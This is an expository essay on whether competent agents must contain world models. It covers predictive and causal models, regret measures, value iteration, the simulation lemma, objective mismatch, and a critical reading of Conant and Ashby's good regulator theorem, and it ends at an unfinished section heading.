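# Does Competent Behaviour Require a World Model?

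## What counts as a world model and what counts as competence

A world model is information about an environment that can be used to predict what follows from each action. An agent with such a model, whether an animal, a robot or a game-playing program, can use it to act well by working out where the available actions lead and taking the one with the best prospects. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the reverse is true, so that an agent that reliably acts well must have a model of its environment. A related question is whether someone who knew only how the agent behaves could work out how the environment works.

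A robot stands in front of a heavy door. Each push opens the door with probability 0.35, and a spring shuts it some time after it opens. The robot does its job as well as possible. What can we infer from its behaviour about the 0.35 probability?

How much an observer can learn about the door from a competent robot depends on the robot's job. If the robot has to open the door and can take as long as it likes, it should push whenever the door is shut, and it will eventually succeed. This behaviour is perfect whether the probability that a push works is 0.35, 0.9 or 0.02, so the observer learns only that pushing sometimes works. Suppose instead that the robot has a single attempt, which it can use on the door or on a hatch that opens half the time. If it picks the hatch, an observer who knows about the hatch and trusts the robot's competence can infer that the door opens no more than half the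 time. The observer still can't tell that the probability is 0.35, but has learned more than from the first job.

### States, actions, policies and regret

An environment is usually described formally as a controlled Markov process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The door has two states, shut and open, and the robot has two actions, push and wait. P(open|shut, push) is 0.35, P(shut|shut, push) is 0.65, and waiting leaves a shut door shut. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a push is no more likely to work after ten failures. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any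 state to any other. The door has a spring to meet that last condition. Without it, the door would stay open after the first successful push, and the robot could not try the push again.

A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action or to probabilities of actions. In a familiar environment whose state the agent can fully observe, the rule needs only the current state and the goal. In an unfamiliar environment, remembering the past also helps, because earlier transitions help to identify how the environment behaves (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). For example, a robot new to the door benefits from remembering how many pushes have failed.

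An optimal policy here is one with the highest achievable probability of success. Regret is how far a policy falls short of that optimum, and theorists measure it in two ways. Suppose a robot has one attempt and can take a door or a hatch. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.5 and taking the door succeeds with probability 0.35, a robot that takes the door has an absolute regret of 0.15 and a relative regret of 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the absolute measure, applied to expected utility. Richens and colleagues use the relative measure, as does Nayebi (2026) in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The choice of measure matters most when success is rare. If the best policy succeeds one time in a hundred and the robot never does, the robot's absolute regret is only 0.01, but its relative regret is 1, the maximum.

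Nayebi gives a formula for policies that choose at random. If the agent takes the worse of two options with probability w, its relative regret is w times the gap between the two success probabilities, divided by the larger one. Suppose the door opens 35% of the time and the hatch 50%. A robot that tries the door 40% of the time and the hatch otherwise has a relative regret of 0.4 × 0.15/0.5 = 0.12. So a low regret limits how often an agent can choose badly, but only where the options differ appreciably. If the hatch instead opened 36% of the time, a robot could always pick the door and keep its relative regret below 0.03.

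### Seeing that a lamp is green and making it green

The transition function describes what follows from the robot's own actions, but not which features of the environment cause which others. Representing those causal relations requires a causal model, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes.

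Suppose a push opens the door exactly when a latch inside it is free, and a lamp beside the door is either green or red. Latch and lamp take new values at every moment. The latch is free 35% of the time. The lamp is green 90% of the time when the latch is free and 10% of the time when it is jammed. The graph is latch → lamp. A robot that sees green should expect a push to open the door. Green and free occur together with probability 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, and green occurs with probability 0.315 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38, so the probability that the latch is free given a green lamp is 0.315/0.38, about 0.83.

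Now an electrician wires the lamp so that it always shows green. This is an intervention, an outside change to how a variable gets its value, written do(lamp = green). To compute its effect, we start with the joint probability as a product with one factor per variable, P(latch) × P(lamp|latch), and remove the lamp's factor because the electrician now sets the lamp. This leaves P(latch), so the probability that the latch is free, given do(lamp = green), is 0.35.

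The arrow can be reversed, so that the lamp drives the latch, with probabilities chosen so that every combination of lamp and latch occurs exactly as often as before. No record of the two, however long, could then be used to distinguish the graphs. But under the reversed graph, wiring the lamp to green frees the latch 83% of the time. Richens and Everitt draw a graph of the same shape for a classifier, with a label and its features in place of the latch and lamp, and note that the joint distribution does not in general determine the arrow's direction. The electrician's visit is also an example of a domain shift, a change in the environment between when an agent learns and when it acts. A robot that had learned to push only on green would learn nothing about the latch from the rewired lamp under the original graph, but its pushes would usually open the door under the reversed one.

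### Three things called a world model

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus even on what a world model should predict. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers reporting progress may not be comparable if they use the term differently. Zhu remarks that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. If the term is used that broadly, competent agents have world models by definition.

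In the weakest sense relevant here, a world model is a representation of the current state of the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan in its internal activity. Roughly, the network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover a simplified state of the world from that activity. They add that the same kind of function must not be able to recover the state directly from the input, since the network would then have contributed nothing. They deliberately leave the effects of actions out of the definition, so an internal signal that tracked whether a door was open or shut would qualify even if it carried no information about how actions affect the door.

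In a second use of the term, standard in reinforcement learning, a world model predicts what actions lead to. Richens and colleagues define it as any approximation to the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound. If a push opens the door 35% of the time, a bound of 0.05 allows any estimate from 0.30 to 0.40. One thing that can be mistaken for such a predictor is a forecast fitted to someone else's record. Suppose a human operator could see the lamp and pushed only on green. A log of those pushes that left out the lamp would show the door opening 83% of the time, but a robot that pushed at arbitrary moments would find that it opens 35% of the time. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the general point that a predictor of outcomes from observed histories and actions "is not automatically an interventional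 world model".

The other is a model of what happens under the agent's own policy. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show how far this can differ from a model of what would happen under any actions. In their example, the agent can either re-toss a hidden bit like a coin or hold it as it is, and gets only a noisy reading of it. Each further hold gives another reading and shifts the belief state, which is the probabilities of the hidden states given everything observed so far. Because the agent could hold forever, a model that covers every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But an agent that never holds more than twice in a row reaches only finitely many belief states, so a finite model can predict all its future interactions with the environment.

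In its strongest use the term means a causal model of the variables, the sort that tells the electrician what rewiring the lamp will do. It is tempting to think that an exact predictor would already contain this. Nayebi separates the two. A transition function does count as interventional knowledge about actions, provided that choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, as do(action) requires. It does not in general fix the causal links between variables at the same moment. The lamp and the latch show why: both graphs give the same probabilities for the next lamp and latch, whatever the robot does, so a robot with a perfect transition function could not say whether fixing the lamp at green would help. (If switching the lamp were one of the robot's actions, the transition function would include the answer.)

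In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) to a full gravitational simulator. A map of the solar system resembles a state representation. An orrery runs forward in time, but its user can't make it follow a different course, so it is rather like a model of the world under one fixed policy. Only the simulator can be used to work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier.

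The main theorems differ in what they are about. Those of Richens and colleagues are about predictors, as are Nayebi's results for fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the work of Richens and colleagues to random choices and hidden states, and is also about predictors. Richens and Everitt prove theirs about causal models. It is clearest to use "world model" for the predictor and to call the other two by their own names.

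### Four grades of competence

"Competent", like "model", can be defined more or less strictly. The least demanding definition is success at one task in one environment, and the open-ended job at the door has already shown how little such success can reveal. Cifuentes gives a similar example with five positions in a row, where steps to the left and to the right succeed with different probabilities. If the goal is to reach either end and then hop straight back to the middle, the best policy heads for the side with the better odds. Its direction shows which probability is larger, but not how large either one is. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) puts the information in a policy that is optimal for one reward at n log m bits, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions in each. For two states and two actions, that is two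 bits, enough to specify the best action in each state.

A more versatile agent pursues many goals in one environment. Its policy is called goal-conditioned because it takes the goal as an input. A goal can consist of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as opening a door, letting it shut and opening it again. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, which is three in this example. Richens and colleagues require the agent's relative regret to stay below some bound on every goal up to a given depth.

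One can instead hold the task constant and vary the environment. Richens and Everitt require a competent agent to do the same task well after each of a large set of domain shifts. This differs from handling many goals in one environment, and neither ability guarantees the other. A robot could achieve every goal it was given at the original door and still fail to cope with a rewired lamp.

Both standards judge an agent by its worst case, so an agent that completely fails a single goal doesn't meet them. A robot that performs optimally on ninety-nine goals and completely fails the hundredth has a worst-case relative regret of 1, though its average is 0.01. Nayebi therefore requires only low average regret over a specified set of tasks. This is closer to how people test real systems, but it makes the choice of tasks critical, because an agent can fail any task left out of the set and still meet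 the standard.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose engineers can set the hatch beside the door to any probability and tell the robot each setting, and the robot always picks the better option. It takes the door when the hatch is at 0.30 and the hatch when it is at 0.40, so the door's probability is between those values. Testing more settings between them narrows the estimate toward 0.35. An imperfect robot's choices give a wider range. If we know only that its relative regret never exceeds 0.1, the same two choices show that the door's probability is between 0.27 and about 0.44.

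Here the robot's competence determines a model. The number is recoverable, meaning that the policy and the stated assumptions determine it exactly or within a stated error. Richens and colleagues, and Richens and Everitt, prove this for their respective kinds of agent.

The claim that competence requires a world model differs from the claim that a model suffices for competence, which hardly anyone disputes. Given enough computing time, an agent with a perfect model can work out the outcome of every action and take the best. Approximate models can also suffice. Richens and Everitt prove that when the errors in a causal model are small, the regret of the policies that can be derived from it grows only in proportion to those errors. These arguments don't establish that an agent needs a model. Nayebi makes the same criticism of the classical results on belief states, which show that an optimal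 controller can work from such a state but not that it has to.

Recoverability also doesn't show that the agent stores a model. The robot at the hatch might be following a printed list that gives "door" or "hatch" for each setting. An observer can extract 0.35 from the list by finding where the answers switch, but it is debatable whether the list is a model of the door. Similarly, a program could predict every noughts and crosses board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

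The last claim is that the agent plans with its model, using it to compare actions before taking one. The robot with the list does not do this. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, but prove nothing about whether the agent uses it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Conversely, a robot might store an excellent model but plan with it so badly that no one could infer the number from its choices at the hatch.

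### Learning with and without a model, and the views in dispute

Engineers make a related distinction between two kinds of training. In model-based learning, the robot estimates the transition function, for example by counting how many of its pushes open the door, and then uses the estimate to choose actions. If the designers already know the probabilities, the robot only has to plan. In model-free learning, the robot adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward each action brings, directly from experience and never explicitly estimates the transition function. Because these labels describe the training procedure, they do not settle what the finished policy contains. A robot with model-free training could make the same choices at the hatch from which an observer recovers 0.35. In a task that gives one unit of reward for opening the door with a single push, its estimate of the reward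 from pushing would itself approach 0.35.

The main views differ over how much competence requires. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, which holds that anything that controls a system well is in some sense a model of that system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from perception and action without an internal one. Richens and Everitt argue that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent that achieves enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model. On another view, an agent needs to model only what its tasks depend on. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) treats two models as equivalent when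 they lead to the same updates in the agent's value estimates, for a given set of policies and value functions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial world model from competence at a restricted set of intended outcomes.

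## From a model to a good policy

A good model is enough for a good policy only if it covers what happens when the agent itself chooses an action, the model's errors are small enough for the length of the task, and the agent has enough computing time to use it. If any of these conditions fails, an agent can have a model that predicts well and still act badly.

### Value iteration

Suppose a robot has to leave a room. It stands at the door, which opens on 35% of pushes. The room also has a hatch that opens on 80% of attempts, but the robot needs one step to walk to it. The environment has three states: at the door, at the hatch and outside. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it gets out and nothing otherwise. We multiply the reward by a discount factor g for each step of delay, so that an early exit is worth more than a late one. With g = 0.9, getting out on the first step is worth 1, on the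 second 0.9 and on the third 0.81.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards. Under the best policy, the values satisfy

V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + g Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]

where R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The robot's model and goal supply everything in this equation except V. Value iteration finds V by setting it to zero everywhere and then computing the right-hand side over and over, each time with the values from the previous pass.

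| Pass | Push the door | Walk to the hatch | Value at the door | Value at the hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.555 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.975 |
| Limit | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.976 |

On the first pass only the next step counts, so pushing looks better than walking. On the second pass, walking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because it leads to the hatch, which now has a value of 0.8. Pushing is worth 0.35 for immediate success plus 0.9 × 0.65 × 0.35 for another try after a failure, or about 0.555. Walking stays ahead from then on, so the optimal policy is to walk to the hatch and keep trying it.

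The transition function does not depend on the goal, so the robot can reuse it for a different one. If delay mattered more, with g = 0.5, the robot could repeat the calculation without observing any more pushes. Pushing the door would be worth about 0.52 and walking 0.44, so the robot would choose the door.

The calculation takes little computing time in small environments. Planning T steps ahead among N states takes about N²T operations when the number of actions is fixed (Kearns and Singh, 2002, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*). In an earlier paper, Kearns and Singh show that the error remaining after k passes is at most g to the power k. The robot's values after four passes are within 0.01 of the true ones, although this bound guarantees only that they are within 0.66.

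If the state changes linearly with the action and the costs are quadratic, as in many problems of keeping a machine close to a set point, the best controller multiplies the current state by a matrix and needs no table of states. Zhu describes how engineers compute that matrix directly from the model.

### Why a record of treated patients can mislead

In value iteration, P(s'|s,a) must be the probability of reaching s' when the agent itself chooses a. A probability estimated from a record of other people's choices may be different, as it was with the log of the operator who pushed only on green.

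Suppose half the patients at a clinic are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. A severe patient recovers with probability 0.4 with the treatment and 0.2 without it. For a mild patient, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The treatment helps both groups, but it would seem harmful to a clerk who records only treatment and recovery. Among treated patients, 80% are severe, so the recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. Among untreated patients, only 20% are severe, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. An agent that used these two rates as its model would withhold the treatment.

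To find the recovery rate when the agent chooses the treatment, we first write the joint probability as P(severity) × P(treatment|severity) × P(recovery|treatment, severity). The agent's decision replaces the doctors' rule, so the middle factor drops out, just as the lamp's factor did when the electrician rewired it. Severity keeps its 50–50 split. Recovery under do(treat) is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and under do(don't treat) it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50. An agent that relied on the clerk's figures would have an absolute regret of 0.15 and a relative regret of 0.23.

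A longer record would not help, just as it did not with the lamp and the latch. The clerk's rates also fit a clinic where doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat and the drug lowers the chance of recovery from 0.68 to 0.50. In that clinic, withholding the drug is correct. Richens and Everitt cite a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

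The clerk's figures are still good forecasts. An insurer who wants to know what share of treated patients will recover, if doctors keep assigning treatment as before, should use 0.50. The figure fails only as a guide to choosing treatments. Recording severity as well would fix this, because treated patients recover more often than untreated ones of the same severity, by 0.2 among severe patients and by 0.1 among mild ones.

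### One causal model for many goals and many changes

The repair works because severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery. A causal model is causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of its variables. Richens and Everitt's Theorem 3 shows that an exact, causally sufficient model determines an optimal policy for any utility that depends on variables in the model, after any "soft" intervention. A soft intervention gives a variable a new probability distribution, which may depend on different causes from before, as long as the graph gains no loops. The theorem also shows that if each probability in the model is off by at most some small ε, the model determines a policy whose absolute regret grows only linearly in ε.

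The clinic illustrates both parts. Suppose the treatment has side effects as bad as a 0.12 loss in the probability of recovery, and the agent can't see how ill a patient is. Treatment raises the average recovery rate by 0.15, so the agent should treat everyone, for a net gain of 0.03. If the agent moves to a ward where only 10% of patients are severe, treatment raises the average recovery rate by 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11. This doesn't outweigh the side effects, so the agent should treat no one. It can work this out without data from the new ward by changing one factor in its old model, the share of severe patients.

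Next, suppose the model wrongly puts the recovery rate of treated mild patients at 0.92 instead of 0.90. The agent now estimates the gain in the new ward at 0.128, wrongly treats everyone, and loses 0.01 per patient. Small errors generally lead to small losses like this one, because they can reverse a choice only when the options are close in value.

In the general proof, a decision's expected utility is built from products of the model's probabilities. An error of at most ε in each probability changes the utility by at most a constant times ε, plus terms in ε² and higher powers that are negligible when ε is small. The decision that is best under the approximate model therefore falls short of the true best by at most an amount roughly proportional to ε.

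The constant depends on the environment and can be large, especially when the agent acts on rare observations. Say a symptom appears in 1% of severe patients and 0.5% of mild ones. In the original clinic, a patient with the symptom is severe with probability 2/3. If the model's rate for mild patients is also 1%, that probability falls to 1/2. An error of 0.005 in one entry changes the agent's estimate by about 0.17.

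Richens and Everitt work with decisions that affect the agent's utility but nothing else in the environment. When the robot walks to the hatch, however, each step changes the state from which the robot has to act next. Researchers in reinforcement learning use a different bound for such tasks.

### How much an error in the transition function can cost

The bound is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved for planning with an estimated model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) presents a later version that is simpler to derive, then improves on it. The simpler version measures the error in a transition function by the L1 distance, which for a given state and action is the sum over all next states of the gap between the true and estimated probabilities. If a push opens the door 35% of the time and the model's estimate is 36%, the gap is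 0.01 for "open" and 0.01 for "shut", so the L1 error is 0.02.

Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the model have the correct rewards, and let e be the largest L1 error for any state and action. Take any fixed policy. Write P for the true transition probabilities under that policy and V for the true values, and P̂ and V̂ for the same things in the model. A value is an immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so

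V = R + gPV and V̂ = R + gP̂V̂.

We subtract one from the other and rearrange:

V − V̂ = g(P − P̂)V + gP̂(V − V̂).

The term g(P − P̂)V is the effect of getting one step wrong. Since the probabilities in P and in P̂ both sum to 1, adding a constant to every value in V would leave this term unchanged. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−g), so we can subtract the midpoint and be left with numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−g)) in size. The term is therefore at most ge/(2(1−g)). The term gP̂(V − V̂) is an average of later errors, discounted once, so it is at most g times the largest error. If D is the largest error, D ≤ ge/(2(1−g)) + gD, and hence

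D ≤ ge/(2(1−g)²).

With g = 0.9 and e = 0.02, this bound is 0.9. The maximum value, from a reward of 1 at every step for ever, is 10, so the policy's value under the model differs from its true value by at most 9% of the maximum.

An agent that plans with the model may also choose a different policy from the one it would choose if the model were accurate. Its loss is the sum of three parts: the model's error in valuing the truly best policy, that policy's value in the model minus the chosen policy's, and the model's error in valuing the chosen policy. The agent chose the policy that does best in the model, so the second part can't add to the loss. The other two are at most 0.9 each, so planning with the wrong model loses at most 1.8 out of 10.

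Because of the square in the formula, long tasks need a much more accurate model. With g = 0.99 and the same error of 0.02, the bound on a fixed policy is 99 out of a maximum of 100, which is almost no guarantee. The bound is this loose partly because its derivation counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the true process and the model still share, which is at least (1 − e/2)^t after t steps. With correct rewards, this gives a bound of 1/(1−g) − 1/(1−g(1−e/2)), which is about 0.83 for g = 0.9 and about 50 for g = 0.99.

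They also show that no better bound is possible. In their example, the agent actually stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a probability of e/2 at each step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. The value calculated from the model is too low by exactly the amount in the bound. So when g is 0.99, an error of one percentage point in a probability can change a value by half the maximum.

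Errors in predicted rewards are less serious than errors in predicted transitions. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), an error of up to r in each predicted reward adds at most r/(1−g), so an error of 0.02 adds at most 0.2 when g is 0.9. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the effect of a transition error grows with the square of the number of steps that matter to the agent, which is roughly 1/(1−g).

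An agent that starts without a model can estimate one by counting outcomes. In 2026 lectures at the University of Washington, Jamieson calls this method "Estimate P, Then Plan". A robot would need roughly 9,000 pushes to estimate the door's 0.35 probability to within 0.01 with about 95% confidence.

Kearns and Singh use their lemma in an algorithm that directs such effort more selectively. It treats a state as known once it has tried each action there often enough, and makes two plans with the known part of the model. One plan aims for the highest reward, the other for the best chance of reaching a state that is not yet known. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan earns a nearly optimal return or the second has an appreciable chance of reaching a new state. The agent reaches a nearly optimal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It may never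 complete its model, because it can stop when the known part supports a good enough policy.

### The cost of planning

N²T operations are few when there are three states. But a building with twenty doors, each open or shut, has about a million states, and N² is then about a trillion. The robot could avoid the full table by sampling possible outcomes from its current state. If it samples ten outcomes for each of two actions, and repeats this from every state it reaches, ten steps of look-ahead produce about ten trillion branches. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* shows that this kind of approach can find nearly optimal actions, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. It also shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

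Hidden states make planning harder still. Suppose half of all doors are loose and open on 60% of pushes, the other half are stiff and open on 10%, and the two kinds look alike. The robot's belief that it faces a loose door starts at 0.5. A failed push lowers it to 0.5 × 0.4/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), about 0.31, and a second failure lowers it to about 0.16. The robot now has to plan for every belief it might reach, rather than for two kinds of door.

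The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With two actions and two possible observations after each, a three-step plan has to specify an action at seven points, one for each sequence of observations so far, so there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. A ten-step plan has 1,023 such points, and the number of plans has more than 300 digits. There are better methods than listing every plan, but even a robot with a perfect model has to compute which plan is best.

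An important exception is a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, where the controller can estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were correct. Zhu calls this the certainty-equivalence principle, and notes that outside such systems an optimal agent may need the whole belief state. For example, after one failed push, the robot's door is more likely to be stiff. If the robot treated that as certain, it would put the chance that the next push works at 10% and would turn to a hatch that opens 20% of the time. The correct chance is 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 25%, so it should push again.

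### Plans that exploit a model's errors

A planner searches for the policy with the highest value in the model. A policy can have a high value there because it is good or because the model overestimates its value, and the search picks up both kinds. Researchers call it model exploitation when the search picks a policy because the model overestimates its value.

A planner can choose the worse policy even when its model is unbiased. Imagine a robot that has one attempt to get out, through any of twenty doors or a hatch. Each door opens on half of all pushes, but the robot has to estimate each door's rate from 25 tries. It knows that the hatch opens 60% of the time. By chance alone, the highest of the twenty estimates will typically be about 68%, and about 91% of the time at least one will be above 60%. The robot will then choose the door with the highest estimate and succeed half the time,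 when the hatch would have given it a 60% chance. The estimates are correct on average, but the robot acts on the most inflated one. It would tend to do worse with more doors, and in a long task a planner has far more than twenty policies to choose from.

The simulation lemma still applies here, since its bound covers the chosen policy as well as the best one. But it requires a limit on the model's error at every state and action, which is rarely available for a learned model. Designers can usually measure only the model's average error on the data they have. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma for that case, with an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Planning tends to increase this term because it searches for a better policy than the old one. Zhu likewise warns that policies trained inside a learned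 model depend on its accuracy along paths that the training data did not cover.

One common precaution is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again, so that errors have less time to build up. Another is to use the model for a more modest purpose, such as learning how to explore. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, for a certain class of environments, a simulator can produce policies for exploring the real environment even if it is too inaccurate for a policy trained in it to work there directly. In these environments, an agent that learns from such exploration needs exponentially less real experience than one that transfers its policy directly or has no simulator.

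### Better prediction and worse control

The more accurate of two models can lead to the worse policy. Suppose a door opens 35% of the time and a hatch 40%, and a robot can try only one of them. Model A estimates these probabilities at 38% and 37%, and model B at 15% and 80%. Model A is far more accurate about both, but a robot using it would choose the door, while a robot using model B would choose the hatch, which is more likely to open. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem "objective mismatch". Engineers train a model to predict well and then use it to control something, and success at prediction doesn't ensure success at control.

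This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which sets an upper limit on the loss. A smaller error lowers the limit, but the actual loss can be anywhere below it. Jamieson gives an exact formula for the error in a policy's value. Each mistake about a transition counts in proportion to how often the policy, when run in the model, reaches the starting state and takes the action. It also counts only to the extent that the predicted next states differ in value from the real ones. If a model is wrong about a corridor that the policy never enters, or about which of two equally good rooms a door leads to, the mistake doesn't affect the agent's estimate of that policy's value. A small mistake about a ledge that the robot passes every day may change the estimate a great deal.

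Standard training does not weight prediction errors by how much they affect the choice of action. A model that learns to predict camera images gets most of its score from walls and floors, which fill most of the picture, and may lose very little by getting the position of a door latch wrong. Many recent systems therefore predict a compressed summary of the agent's observations, which is meant to keep only what matters. But a summary can also be easy to predict because it leaves out too much. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that learns to summarise every situation by the same constant, which makes its next summary perfectly predictable but useless for choosing an action.

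## The claim that every good regulator must be a model

The oldest attempt to prove that good control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Engineers regulating something complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, often began by building a model of it, but they could regard this as one method among several. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that it was necessary. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently. Researchers still cite the paper as proof that good control requires a model, although its theorem is much weaker than its title. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. One is a paper of advice for new graduate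 students in robotics, which cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby consider a system and a regulator that together determine an outcome. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

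In a simple example, the system's state is the weather, the regulator is a machine with four possible actions, and the outcome is the temperature of a wine cellar. One action pumps water from a deep well through pipes in the cellar's walls, which brings the cellar to 12°C in any weather.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool | Circulate well water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 12° | 6° | 0° | 12° |
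| Mild | 18° | 12° | 6° | 12° |
| Hot | 24° | 18° | 12° | 12° |

Conant and Ashby define a successful regulator as one that makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They also mention, but don't adopt, a definition of success as keeping the outcome within some set of good outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and it equals zero when the same outcome always occurs. This measure works even for outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so a machine that kept the wine at 40° all year would be a perfect regulator. Thobani relays a possible defence, that Conant and Ashby may have thought that holding the outcome steady was the hard part and that where to hold it was a matter of choice.

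The proof begins with regulators that choose at random. Suppose half of all days are cold, 30% are mild and 20% are hot. The machine keeps the cellar at 12° on mild and hot days, but on cold days it tosses a coin to decide whether to heat. The cellar is then at 12° on 75% of days and at 6° on the other 25%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the machine heats on 80% of cold days, the cellar is at 6° on only 10% of all days, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If it always heats on cold days, the entropy is zero.

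Whenever a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state of the system, it can lower the entropy in the same way, by shifting probability towards whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. An optimal regulator cannot lower the entropy any further, so in any given state all the actions it might take must lead to the same outcome.

The regulator can still choose at random between actions with the same outcome. On cold days, the machine could toss a coin between heating and circulating well water, since both give 12°. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Replacing the coin toss with a fixed choice doesn't change the outcome. If we do this for every state, the regulator's action becomes a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S), which is the whole theorem. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's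 state exactly, that state and action together fix the outcome, and that the probabilities of the states don't change. For simplicity, it also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

### A regulator that ignores the system

Conant and Ashby count the regulator as a model because the mapping h takes each state of the system to an action of the regulator. This is reasonable for a machine that heats on cold days, does nothing on mild ones and cools on hot ones, because anyone who sees what it is doing can tell the weather.

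But a machine that circulates well water every day is equally effective. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so it also satisfies the theorem, yet it needs no thermometer and its behaviour carries no information about the weather. Thobani gives a similar example, in which a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole from any angle. A putter stuck at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, though it isn't a model of where the hole is.

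The word "every" in the title is wrong too. Thobani points out that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, some good regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. The machine that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between heating and well water is just as good, but it isn't such a function. Conant and Ashby acknowledge regulators of this kind and set them aside as needlessly complex. Thobani doubts that they are, since a device without noise may take more work to build than one with it.

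A deterministic function from states to actions is a policy, so in reinforcement learning terms, Conant and Ashby proved that an agent that can see the whole state loses nothing by following a deterministic policy. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) compares the theorem's "model" to an abstract model of an environment built using only the best action in each state. The two would be essentially the same, and neither would differ much from what model-free learning already produces.

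Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He objects that a regulator that just copied its input to its output would count as a model. He also points out that Conant and Ashby change the problem halfway through. They first describe a regulator that gets information about disturbances and has to work out what to do, but the regulator in their proof receives the system's state directly, so it has nothing left to work out. A commenter on Wentworth's post quotes the mathematician John Baez, who writes that he had trouble even finding the theorem because the paper uses non-standard notation and does not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion. Baez therefore worked out his own guess at the central result.

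The claim can hold for every good regulator if "model" is defined weakly enough. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial. Wentworth instead keeps a demanding notion of a model and looks for conditions under which a regulator must have one.

### Making the regulator remember

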